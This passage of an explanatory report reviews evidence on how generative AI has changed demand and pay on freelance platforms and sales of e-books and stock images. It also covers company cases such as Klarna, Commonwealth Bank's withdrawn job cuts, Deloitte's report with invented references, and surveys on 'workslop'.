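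## Freelance marketplaces

On freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr, clients can hire a stranger to translate a contract, design a logo or repair a web page. Records of these jobs show what clients pay for, which can't be learned from a software team's logs of the code it writes. Within months of ChatGPT's release, clients on these sites were buying less of the work that AI does well, but it is harder to establish what they did instead.

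### Why freelancers feel it first

Upwork has more than 18 million freelancers in 130 categories of work, according to The Letter Two's *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers* (2026). A client posts a job, freelancers bid for it, and the contract ends when the chosen freelancer delivers. A client who decides to use AI next time can stop posting jobs without having to dismiss anyone or pay severance.

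Hui, Reshef and Zhou point out in *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a Brookings summary of their research, that an employee usually keeps the job when AI takes over one of its tasks. But freelancers sell tasks individually, so a client can stop buying just one of them. Many freelancers also complete several projects a month, so researchers can detect a change quickly.

### The first eight months

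Hui, Reshef and Zhou used difference-in-differences to study how Upwork freelancers fared after the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney in spring 2022 and of ChatGPT that November. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in text-heavy services such as copyediting and proofreading won about 2% fewer new contracts a month than would be expected from the trend among freelancers in services that the early tools affected less, such as video editing and data entry. Their monthly earnings fell by about 5% on the same comparison, which implies that they also earned about 3% less per contract. Graphic designers and others in image work lost about as much after the image generators appeared. A general downturn is an unlikely explanation, because the two groups lost work at different times, each after the release of a tool that could do its work. The data covered only six to eight months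 after each release, and the losses were still growing at the end of that period.

Within the same occupation, freelancers with the best ratings and track records lost more contracts and earnings than the rest. Hui, Reshef and Zhou suggest that AI lets weaker freelancers produce work close to that of the best, so clients have less reason to pay for a reputation. This fits the early experiments, in which the weakest workers usually gained the most from AI.

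Demirci, Hannane and Zhu examined 1.4 million jobs posted by clients on a large platform from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for jobs they classed as prone to automation, which Quartz describes as writing and coding work, fell by 21% relative to postings for more manual jobs.

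The estimates of 2% and 21% differ partly because the first counts contracts per freelancer and the second counts job postings. Many postings never lead to a contract, so if the clients who stopped posting were mostly those least likely to hire, postings would fall much more than contracts. Hui, Reshef and Zhou's comparison group included data entry, which language models can do too. If those freelancers also lost work, 2% is too low. But contracts per freelancer can fall even when clients buy as much as before, because AI helps newcomers compete for the same jobs. The number of postings doesn't depend on how many freelancers compete, so the 21% is better evidence that clients wanted less freelance work.

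*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) summarizes a study by Teutloff and colleagues, which found that demand for skills AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%. Demand for skills that complement AI, such as machine learning programming and chatbot development, held steady or rose. The Oxford Internet Institute, where some of the researchers work, adds that demand for the replaceable skills also shifted away from experts, while demand for the complementary ones may shift toward them.

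### Small jobs and beginners

More recent figures come from Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Vollna, which tracks Upwork postings, found that they fell in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. Fiverr had 21.9% fewer active buyers in mid-2026 than a year earlier, but 13% more clients who completed projects worth over $1,000. These figures have no comparison group, so other causes may account for some of the decline. Still, if clients had simply become poorer, we would expect fewer large projects too.

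Entry-level postings have fallen faster than postings overall. Upwork clients marked almost 15% of postings as entry-level in 2024 and less than 9% in 2025. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by another 29%, from 106,485 to 75,268, while all postings fell by 19%. New AI work offers beginners few replacements, since clients mark about 4% of Upwork's AI-related IT postings as entry-level and ask for expert experience in nearly 47%. Students who would once have started with small web repairs now have fewer ways to earn the reviews that larger clients look for.

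AI has also created work for freelancers, though at lower prices. In early 2026 Upwork clients started 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative production than a year earlier, while the average contract paid 13% less, so total spending on these contracts rose by about 65%. Competition may partly explain the lower pay. The platform Freelancer found in 2025 that generative AI projects drew 1.88 times as many bids as ordinary ones.

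### Three cents on the dollar

The platforms' records show when a client leaves but not where the client's money goes next. Stevens tracked both using payments that companies made through Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays invoices. The study covers firms that bought freelance work in both of the first two quarters of 2022 and follows them to the third quarter of 2025. It counts payments to seven marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, and to two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

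Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of these firms' spending that went to the marketplaces fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, and the share that went to the AI companies rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that had paid a marketplace in spring 2022 paid none three years later. The rise in AI's share was more than five times the fall in the marketplaces' share, so most of the AI spending must have been for something other than replacing freelancers.

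To estimate how much AI replaced freelance work, Stevens compared firms by how heavily they had used marketplaces before ChatGPT. Relative to the lightest users, the heaviest cut marketplaces' share of their spending by 15 percentage points and raised AI's share by 0.8 points. Stevens concludes that the heaviest users spent 3 cents on AI for every dollar they cut from freelancers. The estimate for the next-heaviest group is 30 cents, and Stevens thinks the true figure is probably in between. The 3-cent estimate doesn't quite match the paper's other figures, since 0.8 divided by 15 is about 5 cents and the claimed 20-fold to 25-fold saving implies 4 or 5 cents.

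The way Stevens grouped firms probably exaggerates the cuts. Freelance spending comes in bursts. A new company might pay for a website in spring 2022 and need nothing more that autumn. Stevens grouped firms by their marketplace spending that spring alone, so many of the heaviest users would have cut back even if AI had never improved. Their spending was also significantly higher in late 2021 than in early 2022, so it had started to fall before ChatGPT. Stevens notes this problem but considers the later drop much larger and more persistent.

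Stevens is director of applied sciences at Ramp, which sells expense software. Ramp doesn't sell AI models or freelance work, but striking results advertise its data, and it benefits when customers look for ways to spend less. Firms where nearly 3% of spending goes to two AI companies are also unlikely to be typical.

### Did AI do the same work?

Even if AI caused the cuts, 3 cents on the dollar is a measure of spending, not of work done. Suppose a firm used to pay freelancers $10,000 a quarter and now pays $300 for AI. That looks like a saving of 97%, but several things could have happened:

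- Employees took over the work with AI's help and spend 100 hours a quarter on it. At $40 an hour that costs $4,000, so the firm saves 57%.
- The firm gave up $8,000 worth of the work, such as blog posts that few people read, and used AI for the rest. AI replaced $2,000 of freelance work at 15 cents on the dollar.
- AI does all the work, but the results are worth $6,000 less to the firm. The real saving is $3,700.

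Stevens acknowledges that the study can't determine why spending shifted, and that Ramp's payment records leave out the engineers and infrastructure a firm may need to use AI.

There is some evidence that work moved in-house. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analyzed more than 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users. Of the messages about occupation-specific tasks, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the user's own. OpenAI gives the example of a small-business owner who writes advertising copy or reviews a contract. Some of these people would once have hired a freelancer and others would have gone without, but the messages don't show how many fall into each group.

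Lower quality is also likely. When Ramp's data ended, the best AI agent passed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, although that test contains little of the plain writing and translation that clients stopped buying first. Many clients have since paid people to fix AI output. Huxiu reports that Upwork postings for fixing or finishing AI output rose by 70% in a year. In software and in design, they reached about eight times their 2023 level. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, cites a higher figure from the *Guardian* and adds that freelancers complain of low offers for this work. A client might now generate the pictures for a children's book and pay an illustrator only to make the characters consistent and prepare the pages for printing. If the illustrator earns $200 for this instead of $1,000 for the whole book, the client has replaced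 most of the illustrator's work, even though AI alone did not produce a usable book.

Hayden Brown, Upwork's chief executive, said that 23% of businesses that moved work to AI were bringing people back, according to Masters of Scale's *What the jobs report isn't telling you about AI*. Upwork profits when businesses do this, and the figure doesn't show how much of the work went back to people.

How often clients simply dropped the work is unknown. None of these researchers could observe a project that nobody commissioned.

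### What a good profile is worth

Whether clients still pay for quality is easier to study, because Upwork shows them a good deal about each freelancer before they hire. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, collected the profiles of 49,610 freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They sorted the information on each profile into four blocks:

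- self-presentation, such as the freelancer's title, description and skill tags
- credentials, meaning education, past employment and sample projects
- reputation, meaning earlier contracts, ratings, badges and clients' comments
- price, the hourly rate the freelancer asks for

A language model converted the text into numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. For each quarter, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted how many contracts each freelancer would win. They measured each block's contribution to a prediction using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among several contributors.

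In a simplified example, the model has only two blocks, reputation and price, and predicts two contracts for the average freelancer. For one freelancer, it predicts three contracts from reputation alone, 2.5 from price alone, and four from both. Reputation adds 1 if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes after price, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.25. Price adds 0.5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its value is 0.75. The two values add up to the full difference of two contracts between this freelancer and the average. With four blocks, the researchers needed 16 versions of the model.

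Siddiq and Zhang then compared categories with different exposure to AI, from audio production (the least exposed) to translation (the most exposed). After ChatGPT's release, self-presentation, credentials and reputation together lowered predicted demand by 7.8% in the most exposed categories, relative to unexposed ones, while price raised it by 1.1%. In the year to March 2026, the figures were 10.1% and 1.8%. They interpret this as clients relying less on signs of quality and more on price.

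These figures are not enough to support that interpretation. Contracts per freelancer fell by about 7% more in the most exposed categories than in unexposed ones, and Shapley values have to add up to predicted demand, so some of them had to fall. A profile's text also reveals much more about the freelancer's occupation than an hourly rate does. If clients hire fewer translators, the word "translator" in a title, an employment record or an old contract will predict fewer contracts. The contributions of all three blocks will then fall, even if a client choosing between two translators cares about ratings as much as before.

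Siddiq and Zhang also divided freelancers into halves by how much the three quality blocks had added to their predicted demand before ChatGPT. The stronger half's lead in contracts shrank by 6.2% more in the most exposed categories than in unexposed ones, and by 10.3% more in the final year. In a second test, they divided freelancers by price. Demand in the most exposed categories shifted toward the cheaper half by 7.9% in the final year and by a statistically insignificant 3.2% over the whole period. If clients had started treating a high price as a sign of quality, demand would have moved toward expensive freelancers.

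AI now writes many profiles, which may be why polished descriptions have less influence on clients. That doesn't explain why degrees and years of good ratings lost influence too, since AI can't supply those. Siddiq and Zhang think clients expect AI to make freelancers' work more alike, so there is less to gain from paying for a strong record. Clients might also have decided that weaker work is good enough. The researchers didn't see the finished work, so they can't tell which explanation is right. They also couldn't follow individual clients, so they can't rule out that those who cared most about quality left the platform.

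The researchers reconstructed freelancers' reputations for each quarter, but the rest of the profile data and the prices come from March 2026, so they may differ from what clients saw in 2021. Price was already gaining influence before ChatGPT, though only about a seventh as much as it did later. The premium that shrank is in the number of contracts, so freelancers with strong records may still earn more per hour.

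Other evidence on experts' pay is mixed. Huxiu reports that the median top rate clients offered for expert writing, design and marketing fell by about $5 an hour in 2025. Upwork (2026), by contrast, announced that AI was raising the premium on work that requires judgment. Its example is Marcus Grimm, a marketing specialist with over 20 years' experience. Using AI, he went from four clients at ten hours a week each to eight clients at five hours each, and he charges some new clients 20% more per hour. Those new clients pay about 40% less for his weekly work than a client did before, and Grimm still works 40 hours a week. This is consistent with demand for complex work responding strongly to price, but it is a single case that Upwork chose.

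### Bigger projects at nearly the same rate

*Work at the Frontier*, a joint study published by Upwork and OpenAI in November 2026, emphasizes shifting demand and larger budgets for AI-related projects. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the main figures. AI-related postings had fixed budgets about 52% higher than other postings in the same subcategory and month. Clients who paid by the hour offered only 1.5% more, while hired freelancers worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. The data run to April 2026 and show associations, not causal effects.

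Most of the larger budget therefore seems to reflect larger projects rather than higher hourly pay. By contrast, Upwork's earlier *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* claims that freelancers doing AI-related work earn over 40% more per hour than others. That figure appears to compare all AI-related work with all other work, so much of the gap may exist because programmers charge more than, say, data-entry clerks. The gap almost disappears when work is compared within the same subcategory.

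Both companies have an interest in showing that AI and freelancing grow together. Upwork earns money from the contracts on its platform, and OpenAI sells the tool that clients might use instead. They are also business partners. ChatGPT users can search for Upwork freelancers inside ChatGPT, and the companies offer AI training and certificates to freelancers, according to HRTech Cube's *Upwork’s Work Marketplace Comes to ChatGPT*. The 1.5% figure is more credible because it is unflattering. The emphasis on larger budgets is less credible, because a larger budget for each AI project doesn't show how many translations and logos clients no longer buy.

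### From freelancers to employees

Freelance work is probably where AI replaces people most easily. Most freelance jobs have a clear end product and seldom require the knowledge of customers or internal systems that employees often need. Hui, Reshef and Zhou warn that their results may not carry over to traditional employment.

If AI takes over writing advertisements, a freelancer who sells only advertisements loses all their work, while a marketing assistant who spends 30% of the week on them still has 70% of a job. An employer with ten such assistants could reorganize their work and cut up to three positions, but an employer with only one would still need that assistant. Reorganizing may also take years, so employees' losses could be smaller and come later than freelancers'.

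Some of the work that freelancers lose could go to employees. If an office assistant uses AI to make the leaflets that the firm used to buy on Fiverr, the platform loses a client and the assistant's job becomes a little more secure. Adding the fall in freelance contracts to an estimate of lost office jobs would then overstate the total loss of work.

The reduced influence of credentials may carry over better to ordinary hiring, because employers also choose between strangers based on résumés. Siddiq and Zhang think a similar change could happen there. But an employer expects to keep a new employee for years, so it has more reason than someone buying a single logo to care who is good at the work.

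## Books, images and articles: how buyers respond to cheaper, weaker products

Researchers can learn more about the quality of AI replacements from shops that sell finished products than from freelance platforms, whose records show that a client stopped buying but not how good the replacement was. The shops list books or pictures made with AI in the same catalog as those made without it, so researchers can examine both the products and their sales. Buyers may choose a weaker product because it is cheap or because nothing better exists, or they may ignore it. The AI product may also be just as good. Researchers have found all of these outcomes, in different markets.

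### The extra e-books

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted new English-language e-books on Amazon. Releases ran at about 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022 and exceeded 300,000 in late 2025. The researchers ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books through an AI-text detector from Pangram Labs, and counted a title as an AI book unless the detector classified the whole preview as human-written. The share of AI books was close to zero through 2022, rose to 30% during 2023 and passed 60% during 2025. The release counts support these estimates, because if people still released 100,000 books a month without AI, two thirds of 300,000 releases would be AI books.

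Amazon doesn't publish sales, so Reimers and Waldfogel measured a book's use by its number of reader ratings, which tracks sales closely. Because older books have had longer to collect ratings, the researchers used the growth in ratings between February and April 2026 to estimate how many each book would have six years after release. By this estimate, AI books got 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month, and their average star rating was about 0.2 lower. They had fewer readers even though they cost $7.93 on average, against $16.53 for the rest. Some of the gap may exist because readers never came across the AI books, and rating counts can't separate this from readers disliking them.

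As with iPhone apps, more books can find a modest audience even when the average book gets worse. Reimers and Waldfogel found this pattern. The 200 most-used new books in each category and month attracted no more readers than before AI, but lower-ranked books attracted more.

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram's AI detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels that had sold at least occasionally on Amazon. Novels with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the titles and 12% of early sales. Their share of sales in the sample rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20% by spring 2026. Readers thus ignore most AI books but buy a few in large numbers, and one novel in the sample sold 80,431 copies in a year.

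These purchases don't show that readers knowingly accept AI writing. Amazon requires authors to tell it when a book contains AI-generated text, but it doesn't tell buyers. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestsellers. Only 4.4% of the reviews accused the book of being AI-written, but 13 of the 37 reviews of books about generative AI did. Reviewers who suspected AI complained more than other dissatisfied readers about shallow content and poor presentation. Some of them probably meant only that the writing was formulaic, but others gave evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Half of the critical reviews of the most suspected book mentioned AI, but it still averaged 4.1 stars, so the rating alone wouldn't have warned buyers.

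### What readers gained

Consumer surplus is what buyers were willing to pay minus what they paid. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated it for each year's new books with and without the AI books. They used a nested logit model to infer how much readers value a book from how many choose it. The model also requires a number *σ* between 0 and 1 for how easily one book replaces another. If *σ* is 0, a reader who can't get a book is no more likely to pick another book than to do something else. If it is close to 1, nearly every such reader picks another book.

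When new e-books are a small part of what people could spend their time and money on, the model simplifies to

gain from AI books ≈ (1 − *x*)^(−(1 − *σ*)) − 1

where *x* is the AI books' share of all use of that year's new books. Reimers and Waldfogel set *σ* at 0.443, from their earlier research, and found a gain of 7.2% for 2025. Working backward, that implies an *x* of about 12%. Their results for other values of *σ* (a gain of 9.8% at 0.25 and 3.2% at 0.75) imply the same 12%. More than half of 2025's new books contained AI text, but they accounted for only about an eighth of the reading. The gain is smaller than 12% because many of their readers would otherwise have chosen another book.

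The estimate has changed a good deal. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel calculated that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus from books by 25% to 50%. They compared books released before and after AI arrived, without checking any of them for AI text. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) describes a later version with a gain of 5% to 10%. In that version, the whole gain came from the larger number of releases, and consumer surplus would have fallen by 13% if average quality had dropped without that increase. The May 2026 revision gives the 7% figure, and in the latest summary Reimers and Waldfogel say only that the gain was modest.

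Even a modest estimate of the gain may be too high. In this kind of model, an additional product can never make buyers worse off, so the estimate leaves out the time readers lose searching through three times as many new books.

### Articles about neglected companies

Readers have a better reason to accept weaker work when the alternative is nothing. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem* summarizes a study by Bradshaw, Ma, Yost and Zou of about 76,000 articles on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish analyses of companies. The share of articles that AI detectors flagged rose from 1.6% to 13.5% after ChatGPT's release, then fell steeply when the site banned AI writing in 2023.

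The researchers measured how useful readers found an article by comparing trading in the company's shares in the ten minutes before and after publication. Trading volume rose by 15.6% after human articles and by 8.0% after AI-assisted ones. AI-assisted articles also drew fewer comments, and the site's editors were less likely to feature them. But writers who adopted AI published 33% more articles than those who didn't, and many of the extra articles covered small companies that analysts had neglected. At the peak of AI use, the proportion of companies with any coverage had risen from about 40% to 47%, and shares had become 5% to 6% easier to trade by the researchers' measure of liquidity.

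These companies are like the shops in the earlier example that bought AI product descriptions because a human writer cost more than the text was worth to them. A mediocre analysis of a small company does little harm to good analysis if nobody was going to write a better one. Trading volume is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, because an accurate article that confirms what investors already believe may cause few trades.

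AI-assisted articles by contributors with at least 18 months on the site also moved trading significantly more than those by people who had joined just after ChatGPT's release. In *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues report a more favorable result for Seeking Alpha, where the opinions in AI-assisted posts helped predict later share returns. On WallStreetBets, a forum known for speculative trading, they found signs that AI use was associated with distorted beliefs.

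### Pictures at the same price

Buyers of stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license, have responded much more favorably to AI. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large marketplace that began accepting AI images in December 2022 if sellers labeled them, but kept its ban on AI images featuring real brands. They could therefore use difference-in-differences to compare searches for ordinary subjects, such as "tennis ball", with searches for brands such as Starbucks.

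Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, has since updated the estimates:

| Monthly outcome | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +78% | +136% |
| Active artists | +88% | +47% |
| Artists not using AI | −23% | −29% |
| Total sales | +39% | +82% |
| Sales of non-AI images | fell | −28% |
| Average quality | +2% | +10% |

By the newer figures, a market that would have sold 100 images without AI sells 182 with it: 72 non-AI images and 110 AI images. About a quarter of the AI sales therefore replace sales by other artists, and the rest are additional.

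Customers pay the marketplace a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and an AI image counts the same as a photograph, so buyers got no discount for choosing AI images. Sellers also had to label the AI images, so many buyers must have found them at least as suitable as the alternatives. With books, by contrast, AI titles cost less and attracted fewer readers.

The finding about quality is less certain than the finding about sales. Goldberg and Lam trained software on images from before the change to predict which ones would sell, and used the prediction as their measure of quality. Images that resemble earlier successes therefore score higher, and the measure could miss faults that only AI images have. The sales figures are also approximate, because the researchers could see whether an image had ever sold but not how often.

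Goldberg also found that AI images cluster around similar subjects and styles, which may limit how much they add for buyers. Images probably did better than books partly because the image marketplace screens products more strictly. Its staff review every image for technical quality and reject near-copies, while almost anyone can publish on Amazon. In *AI-Assisted Writing*, Krass describes a man with 445 ChatGPT-written books on sale who tries to add ten a week, the most that Amazon allows. Some have never sold a copy.

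### Judging without knowing the maker

Experiments can separate a product's quality from its reputation by hiding who made it. Walsh's *Study gauges how people perceive AI-created content* describes one in which Zhang and Gosline collected advertising copy for five products and persuasive messages for five campaigns, such as eating less junk food. Professional writers produced one set, GPT-4 produced another, and two more combined human and AI work. People who didn't know the source preferred the AI's version. Knowing the source raised their ratings of work with human involvement but didn't lower their ratings of the AI's work. Zhang and Gosline call this human favoritism, as distinct from an aversion to AI.

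Newer models have done well in similar tests. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), 800 people compared pairs of advertisements and preferred the AI's version 59.1% of the time. In an earlier test with 400 people and text tailored to readers' personalities, the AI and the human experts had tied. Participants who correctly recognized an AI advertisement were 21 percentage points less likely to prefer it. Flaws in the advertisements may explain part of that difference, since people probably recognize AI work most easily when it looks wrong.

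Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, had people spend money, whereas participants who only choose between advertisements spend nothing. They asked 296 American amateurs and 180 people with creative jobs, including 51 from the video game industry, to improve simple computer games by sending instructions to an AI coding agent. For the competing games, a language model wrote a single set of instructions for the same agent and never tested the result. Buyers then stated what they would pay to play an improved game for at least a minute instead of the original, under rules that made an honest answer their best choice. The designers received whatever buyers were willing to pay.

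On average, buyers offered 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. The professionals' games also earned less than the AI's, by 0.16 standard deviations. Buyers rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative. Before they saw the AI's idea, amateurs had predicted that their own game would earn 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals had predicted 17 cents more.

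The result applies to ideas for very small products. Both sides used the same AI to write the code, and the people had only three rounds of instructions. Professionals wrote an average of 89 words per game and the AI wrote 235, so some of its lead may come from describing more features. A studio that spends a year on a game uses skills that this experiment did not test.

### What a label changes

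Conlon and Schwardmann also told some buyers whether a person or AI had designed each game. The AI's lead was 6.0 cents among these buyers and 6.8 cents among those who weren't told, a statistically insignificant difference. Buyers who were told remembered the designer correctly for 93% of games, so they hadn't overlooked the information. The other buyers couldn't distinguish the AI's games from the human ones. They put the chance that a person had designed a game at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the human ones.

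Labels have a clearer effect on opinions. Dibia cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people tend to assume that a person made the pictures they like, and they think less of a picture after learning that AI made it. The study had no data on purchases. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels make content seem less accurate but have limited other effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), a policy message was about equally persuasive whether it was labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human expert or unlabeled.

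People thus rate AI work lower when asked, but the evidence that they act on this is weak. The best market test is the stock image marketplace, where sales rose even though every AI image was labeled. Labels may still help people who want human work find it, as Zou argued for online platforms, but most buyers may not pay extra for it. Novels and paintings could be exceptions, because readers and collectors often care about a particular author or artist, while few people care who designed a game they play for a minute.

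### Authors and artists

AI books don't seem to have driven established authors out of the market. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who had published before AI have released more books since 2024, while their output of books without AI text held steady. More than 40% of books by authors who first published after 2022 contain AI text, compared with about 10% of books by returning authors. The most successful returning authors use AI least.

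Differences between authors explain much of the gap in use between AI books and others. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap was 35% to 40% as large as when they compared books across authors. In 2023, an author's AI books got about 35% fewer ratings than their other books. The difference shrank over the next two years, probably because the models improved.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report less reassuring results for earnings. They compared novels released in 2023 and 2025 by their revenue from pre-orders and the first 90 days on sale. Among novels with no AI text, revenue per selling book fell in seven of eight genres. Human authors also held a smaller share of the top 25 places in genres with more AI books, about 63% where AI was most common and 88% where it was rarest. Their comparison of 38-fold growth in the catalog with 9-fold growth in quarterly revenue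 overstates the crowding, because the catalog is a running total that starts with books released in January 2023. After 13 quarters, it would be 13 times as large even if the number of new releases each quarter never changed.

A general fall in spending on e-books could also have reduced revenue per book. However, the researchers point out that revenue per human-written book rose by 35% in fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, the genre that AI reached last and to the smallest extent. But that genre may have become more popular. The two studies of books are compatible, since authors can keep publishing while each book earns less, and some may publish more for that reason.

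Artists who sell stock images without AI have lost more. Their sales fell by 28%, and the number still active fell by 29%. In *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), Goldberg says that those who left were probably the weaker ones. This fits the 2% rise in the quality of non-AI images. Some may have started using AI rather than leaving. The artists who remained moved into more specialized subjects.

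The difference between authors and artists may come from how buyers choose. A reader often wants the next book by a particular author, whereas an editor who needs a picture of a gas pump seldom cares who took it. Evidence from Pixiv, a website for anime and manga art, is consistent with this. According to *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026), illustrators who didn't adopt AI posted significantly less after a major image generator appeared, and viewers bookmarked their work less. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs a consistent style across pictures, which was hard for the AI.

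Some artists may withdraw for reasons other than lost sales. Fu (2026), in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, studied two Chinese art platforms. Artists became less active on Lofter after it launched its own AI image generator, and at least temporarily more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art. If many artists are reacting to a platform's attitude to AI as well as to competition from AI, platforms have some control over how many human artists stay.

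## Company reports and surveys: replaced staff, reversals and rework

When a company gives its staff's work to AI, managers make the choice but customers or colleagues use the result, whereas someone who licenses a weaker picture chooses it for their own use. A few companies have said publicly how this went, and researchers have surveyed thousands of executives and employees about it.

### Klarna's customer service

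In 2024 Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, told shareholders that the company's AI assistant was doing the work of 700 employees, according to Finextra. Klarna's workforce had fallen from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year, mainly because it did not replace people who left, and Siemiatkowski hoped to reduce it to 2,000.

Klarna reported that the time to resolve a query fell from 11 minutes to two and that customer satisfaction held steady. But in May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality", a remark quoted in PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Klarna began recruiting customer service agents again and promised that customers could always reach a person.

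CX Today's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* says the remark seems to contradict the earlier figures, and suggests that the scores may have slipped later or that other measures got worse. An average can also hide a problem with difficult cases. Suppose 90 of every 100 customers have a simple question and rate the service 4.5 out of 5 whether a person or AI answers. The other ten have a complicated dispute, and their average rating falls from 4 to 3 when AI takes over. The overall score drops only from 4.45 to 4.35.

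Klarna only partly reversed course. CX Today's *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* reports that the company kept the assistant. Klarna announced a recruitment drive in customer service, but not a return to 5,000 employees. It seems to still use AI for much of the work and people for the part AI did badly.

### Forty-five jobs and 2,000 calls

In late July 2025, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro. On August 21 the bank withdrew the cuts and apologized. In a statement carried by the Cootamundra Herald, it said its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank also told Information Age that it had been wrong to say the jobs were no longer needed.

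The Finance Sector Union had disputed the bank's figures. It said calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones, according to TechRadar's *Now that's an embarassing U-turn*. The dispute was about the number of calls, so it provides little evidence of how well the bot answered them.

Even the bank's own figure looks too small to justify the cuts. For 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about 44 calls each, so the bot would have saved 45 full-time jobs only if each call had taken up about 50 minutes of an employee's time. The bank had introduced the bot to handle simple requests, which probably take much less time than that.

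### The report with invented references

Deloitte Australia's case shows how errors in AI-assisted work can reach a paying client, though the firm did not announce that it had replaced any staff. The Australian government paid Deloitte 440,000 Australian dollars (about $290,000) for a report on the enforcement of welfare rules, and published it in July 2025. Newsday (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, found references to academic papers that don't exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations then wrote to Deloitte that the allegations were serious and asked for an answer the same day, according to letters the department released.

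Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a $290,000 report in which it had used AI (Paoli, 2025). It disclosed its use of a language model in the corrected version and maintained that the changes did not affect the findings or recommendations. Fortune (2025) later reported that a million-dollar Deloitte report for a government in Canada also contained fabricated research.

Neither the firm nor the client caught the errors before publication. An outsider could prove them because anyone can look up a reference. It is harder to prove that an argument is weak or a summary is careless, so clients probably notice and complain about only some of the faults in AI-assisted reports.

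### Which cases become public

These cases show that companies sometimes replace people too early, but not how often. A union, an outside expert or a chief executive drew attention to each one. A company whose chatbot works well has nothing to retract and may prefer not to advertise that it needs fewer people, so published cases probably overstate how often such replacements fail.

The reversals have continued in 2026. International Business Times UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) names Ford, where the problem involved AI quality control, and Klarna. Clear examples of AI work that held up in 2026 tend to be tasks rather than whole jobs, such as the basic chart-making that Epoch AI now partly automates.

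An IBM survey found that only one AI project in four delivered the expected return, according to Fortune (2025). This figure doesn't show how often companies reverse decisions to replace staff with AI, because most AI projects don't replace anyone, and a project can miss its target and still be worth keeping. IBM also sells AI products and advice to companies that want better results.

### Workslop

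Rework inside companies is less visible than a refund. *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, September 2025) introduced the term "workslop" for AI output that looks finished but leaves the real work to whoever receives it. An example would be a polished ten-page meeting summary that omits the decision, so each reader has to ask someone who was there.

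The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online. *The hidden cost of workslop*, BetterUp's report, says that 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of all the work they received. Each incident took them an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month per affected employee, or $9 million a year for an organization of 10,000 people. That total is correct if only the affected 40% bear the cost (4,000 × $186 × 12 is about $8.9 million). Another BetterUp page, *Workslop is the new busywork*, gives $186 as the cost per employee, which would bring the total to about $22 million.

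Another weakness of the survey is that respondents had to remember incidents and estimate how long they took. It also has no comparable figure from before AI, when, as Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out, employees were already writing bad memos and slide decks. If a colleague who used to send one poor memo a week now sends one poor AI memo instead, AI has added nothing to the recipient's work.

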